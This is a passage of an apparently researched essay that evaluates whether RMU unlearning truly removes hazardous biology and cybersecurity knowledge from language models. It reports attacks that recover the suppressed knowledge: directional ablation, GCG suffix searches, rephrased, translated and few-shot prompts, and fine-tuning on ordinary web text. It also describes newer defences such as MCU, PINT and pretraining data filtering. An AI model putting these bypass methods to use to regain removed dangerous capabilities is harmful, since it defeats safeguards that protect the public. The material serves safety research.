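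The other objection, which also applies to ablation, is that the result may depend on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues scored fine-tuned models both by which answer letter the model gave the highest probability and by how probable it rated the full text of each answer. Unlearned models tended to regain the original accuracy on the first measure but often not on the second, particularly those trained with NPO. Łucki and colleagues' 64.7% is a letter score, so it shows that the RMU model can again recognise about as many correct answers as the original could. It is less certain that the model can also produce and explain them. A fairly easy way to find out would be to grade written answers from the Zephyr model after per-layer ablation alongside those from the original.

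## What the finding means for unlearning as a safeguard

Hidden knowledge is dangerous only if someone can recover it, and directional ablation requires access to a model's activations or weights. How much RMU's shallowness matters therefore depends on what access people have. Some can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers, while others can also fine-tune it through the company's interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and change them.

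### Users who can only send prompts

A user of a hosted model sees only its text and perhaps its logits (the scores it gives to possible next tokens), so they cannot ablate anything. Shallow unlearning could therefore protect a hosted model as well as real erasure would, provided that every hazardous prompt triggers the distortion.

Li and colleagues tested RMU against GCG, an automated search for a string that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. They used one biology question and one cybersecurity question that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. The search overcame the original model's refusals in under 50 steps. With the RMU version, it still elicited only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours.

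Two questions are a very small sample, and GCG may work better against refusal than against RMU. GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin its reply with chosen words, and a model that has begun to comply usually continues. On the biology question, the RMU model wrote the first few chosen words, then repeated "more". Doshi and Stickland (2024) note in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that Łucki and colleagues recovered performance with a modified GCG, but running it required the model's weights.

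Doshi and Stickland tried prompts that an outsider could write. They rephrased or translated the questions, or put five answered questions on another subject in front of them. Their abstract reports that such changes can raise accuracy more than tenfold, but those cases involve LLMU, a different unlearning method. For RMU, the most effective prompt in each case gave these results on WMDP:

| RMU model and test | Original model | RMU, plain prompt | RMU, best prompt | Share answered (plain, best) | Correct when answered (plain, best) |
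|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, biology | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 37%, 91% | 39.1%, 32.1% |
| Zephyr, cybersecurity | 42.0% | 10.6% | 24.1% | 27%, 65% | 39.8%, 37.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 36%, 70% | 29.6%, 30.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 18%, 60% | 33.6%, 27.4% |

Scores can fall below 25% here because a question without a usable answer counts as wrong. Dividing overall accuracy by accuracy on answered questions gives the share answered. The better prompts improved scores almost entirely by raising this share, and rarely made the answers more accurate. Zephyr's 29.3% on biology is slightly below the 31.2% measured for the same model with ordinary prompts by Li and colleagues, whose method always counted the letter the model rated highest.

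Prompting worked better on a version of Llama that Doshi and Stickland had trained with RMU to forget biology in general, using Wikipedia articles. It raised the model's accuracy from 13.6% to 37.6%, or from 34.2% to 42.4% counting only the questions it answered. The original model scored 69.6%. So prompts can sometimes partly bypass RMU.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tests eight unlearning methods, assuming a user who sees outputs and logits and knows which subject the developer wanted to remove. RMU withstood the prompts, while another method, ELM, reached 57.3% accuracy after the testers added irrelevant text to the prompt. The paper describes RMU's unlearning as robust, which is fair if it means robust to those prompts. This isn't evidence that RMU removed the knowledge, because ablation recovers much of it. It is also weak evidence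 that untried prompts would fail.

This protection can make the model fail on ordinary users' harmless questions, as its breakdown on the question about bacteria showed. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compare the words that cause such breakdowns to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. They address the problem by adding a little random noise to the activations on retain text during unlearning, which makes the model less sensitive to stray forget-set words.

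### Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model

Some companies fine-tune a model on training examples that a customer submits, then give the customer access to the result. A hostile customer could use this service to break a model's safeguards. Li and colleagues propose that the company apply unlearning after fine-tuning, just before deploying the model. In a comment under *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, one of the WMDP paper's authors said they had mostly had this setting in mind. The customer cannot change the weights after the company applies RMU and can only send prompts. Shallow unlearning should then protect against this customer about as well as against any other user who sends prompts.

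The order of unlearning and fine-tuning matters. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned RMU models on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. Zephyr's scores returned to 65.7% on biology and 41.1% on cybersecurity, within a point of the original model's, and Llama's rose slightly above the original level. If a company applied RMU once and let customers fine-tune the model afterwards, a well-meaning customer could undo the unlearning without noticing.

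The company would therefore have to run RMU again on every customer's model. Doshi and Stickland needed about 20 minutes on one GPU for a model of seven or eight billion parameters, so the computation seems manageable at that size. The bigger problem may be that the customer's model loses some of what the customer has just taught it, since the retain set is general Wikipedia text and does nothing specific to protect that training.

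Li and colleagues did not test this arrangement directly. Their evidence of robustness comes from linear probes and GCG attacks on models that no customer had altered. It is still unknown whether RMU works as well on a model that a hostile customer has prepared.

They also suggest a way to limit the harm to legitimate work. A company could check the identity and purpose of virologists or security researchers and give approved users the original model, while everyone else gets the unlearned one.

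### Anyone with the weights

Li and colleagues claim less for open models. They argue that unlearning before release would stop people from misusing a model "out of the box", but they acknowledge that it does not prevent relearning. Training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the WMDP-Cyber score, so they concluded that RMU "does not mitigate risks from open-source models". That experiment applied CUT, the method's first release, to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr, but Doshi and Stickland's results for RMU agree with it.

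Arditi and Chughtai's finding makes the problem worse by making recovery easier. Li and colleagues' test needed a collection of text on the forgotten subject. Ablation needs no training, and the OpenWebText result shows that people who do train the model can use almost any text. RMU may still stop someone who downloads a model and only sends it prompts, but it offers very little protection against anyone with modest technical skill. The same applies to a hosted model if someone steals its weights.

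### Unlearning or robust refusal

The WMDP author who commented on the post welcomed the analysis but was "confused whether RMU should still be classified as an unlearning method" or as a robust form of refusal. The author suggested calling it "circuit breaking" instead, a term from later work by Zou and colleagues that extended RMU to other kinds of harm.

One of the post's two authors replied that they personally distinguish refusal from unlearning and circuit breaking. In their view, refusal acts like a classifier in front of the model, and a jailbreak fools the classifier while leaving the capability intact. Unlearning and circuit breaking try to interfere with the capability itself, so that an attacker gains nothing by fooling the classifier. A late comment, also from a WMDP author, pointed out that the WMDP paper had already acknowledged RMU's weakness to people with access to the weights,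 and cited the fine-tuning test.

By the reply's criterion, RMU is more like refusal, because the model detects hazardous text and keeps most of the underlying capability. *Beyond Forgetting* contains some evidence that training contributes the detector. Adding a concept vector to a model's activations at run time, without training, either left the WMDP and MMLU scores unchanged or lowered both. Fine-tuning the model with such a vector as the target lowered WMDP to near chance and MMLU by only a few points.

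After detection, a refusing model declines in its opening words, so an attacker who changes those words often succeeds, whereas an RMU model keeps distorting its own computation as it writes. This may explain why GCG was so much less effective against RMU, and it is a practical advantage in a hosted model. Łucki and colleagues question whether unlearning has advantages over safety training. Their doubt seems justified when attackers have the weights, since ablating a direction can remove either safeguard. "Robust refusal" is therefore probably the most accurate of the proposed names.

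### How newer methods respond

*Beyond Forgetting*, first published in January 2026, acknowledges that its own methods may amount to "superficial masking". One method sets the target activation for hazardous text to a + c·v, where a is the original activation, v is a fixed unit vector and c scales it. The forget loss is zero when the model adds exactly c·v and changes nothing else. Training therefore aims explicitly for what Arditi and Chughtai inferred that RMU roughly does. With a random v, the average WMDP score of Zephyr-7B fell from 54.4% to 25.6%. Since a method that aims only to add a vector can reduce the score to about chance, the drop alone is not evidence that the model's hazardous knowledge was erased.

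Other researchers have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the directions along which a model's activations vary. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounts for the rest. They found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that retraining quickly changes them back. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change along component k that retraining reverses is roughly

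1 − exp(−b·σ_k²·T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of retraining steps and b is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that training has to work on the minor ones. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure of retraining on some questions and testing on others. The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP-Cyber. After unlearning and retraining, the RMU model scored 54.6%, and adding MCU lowered this only to 53.9%. The effect may be small because the modified loss still has a fixed target vector, so training can lower the loss by adding the same vector to every activation.

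MCU did better when combined with MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking pushes each MLP block's output to be at right angles to its original output, rather than toward a fixed target. CIR filters the dominant components out of the training updates. With all three, the model scored 31.6% after retraining, and its MMLU score barely changed. Without MCU, it scored 37.2%, so most of the gain over RMU came from the other two.

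This is a marked improvement. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about Deeb and Roger's study, reports that no technique came close to halving held-out accuracy after retraining, whereas this combination nearly does. However, the test set has at most 157 questions, so the standard error of a single score is almost four points or more. The gap between 54.6% and 31.6% is far too large to be chance, but the part due to MCU is less certain.

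Shkabrii and colleagues take another approach with PINT (Prefix-representation Independence of the Next Token), which they published in November 2026. To reproduce a memorised passage, a model's final activations must carry information about which token comes next. PINT reduces that dependence on the forget set and leaves the activations free to vary in other ways, whereas RMU pushes them all towards one point. Its forget loss is a statistic called HSIC, which is zero exactly when two quantities are independent. They prove that

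EM − EM₀ ≤ C·√HSIC,

where EM is the share of forget-set tokens that the model predicts correctly, EM₀ is the share it would get right by chance and C depends on the model. If the activations carry no information about the next token, the model can only guess.

PINT cut Llama-3-70B's WMDP-Cyber score from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its MMLU score fell by 0.2 points. In a test with invented people, a model had to forget some people's occupations but remember their university subjects. Accuracy on the subjects fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, but only to 97% with PINT.

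Neither result shows that the knowledge has left the weights, and the bound concerns only activations. Linear probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from any rival method, but they also read only activations, so retraining would be a better test.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. As Li and colleagues objected, people could put the information back by fine-tuning, but they would first have to find it. After RMU, the knowledge is still in the model, and fine-tuning on unrelated text is enough to bring it out.

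*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford, who found that undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute than undoing safeguards added after pretraining.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, using medical knowledge as the test case. They removed medical text from the pretraining data and interleaved normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. They then fine-tuned the model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, to see how quickly it could catch up with an unfiltered model. At one billion parameters, catching up took over 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone. The model is small, and they measured how well it predicts text, which may not track how much it could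 help someone. This kind of suppression also has to happen during pretraining, so it cannot help with existing models.

A developer with an existing model could apply unlearning to it, then train a fresh model to imitate its outputs. The new model would not start from the old weights, so knowledge that never appears in the outputs should be unlikely to transfer. This would take far more compute than RMU's few hundred training batches, and the developer would have to keep the new model from learning to imitate the unlearned model's gibberish.

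Some developers already rely on filtering training data. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the data for the protein model ESM3-open leaves out many viral proteins. Doshi and Stickland wrote that they knew of no system that used RMU or LLMU.
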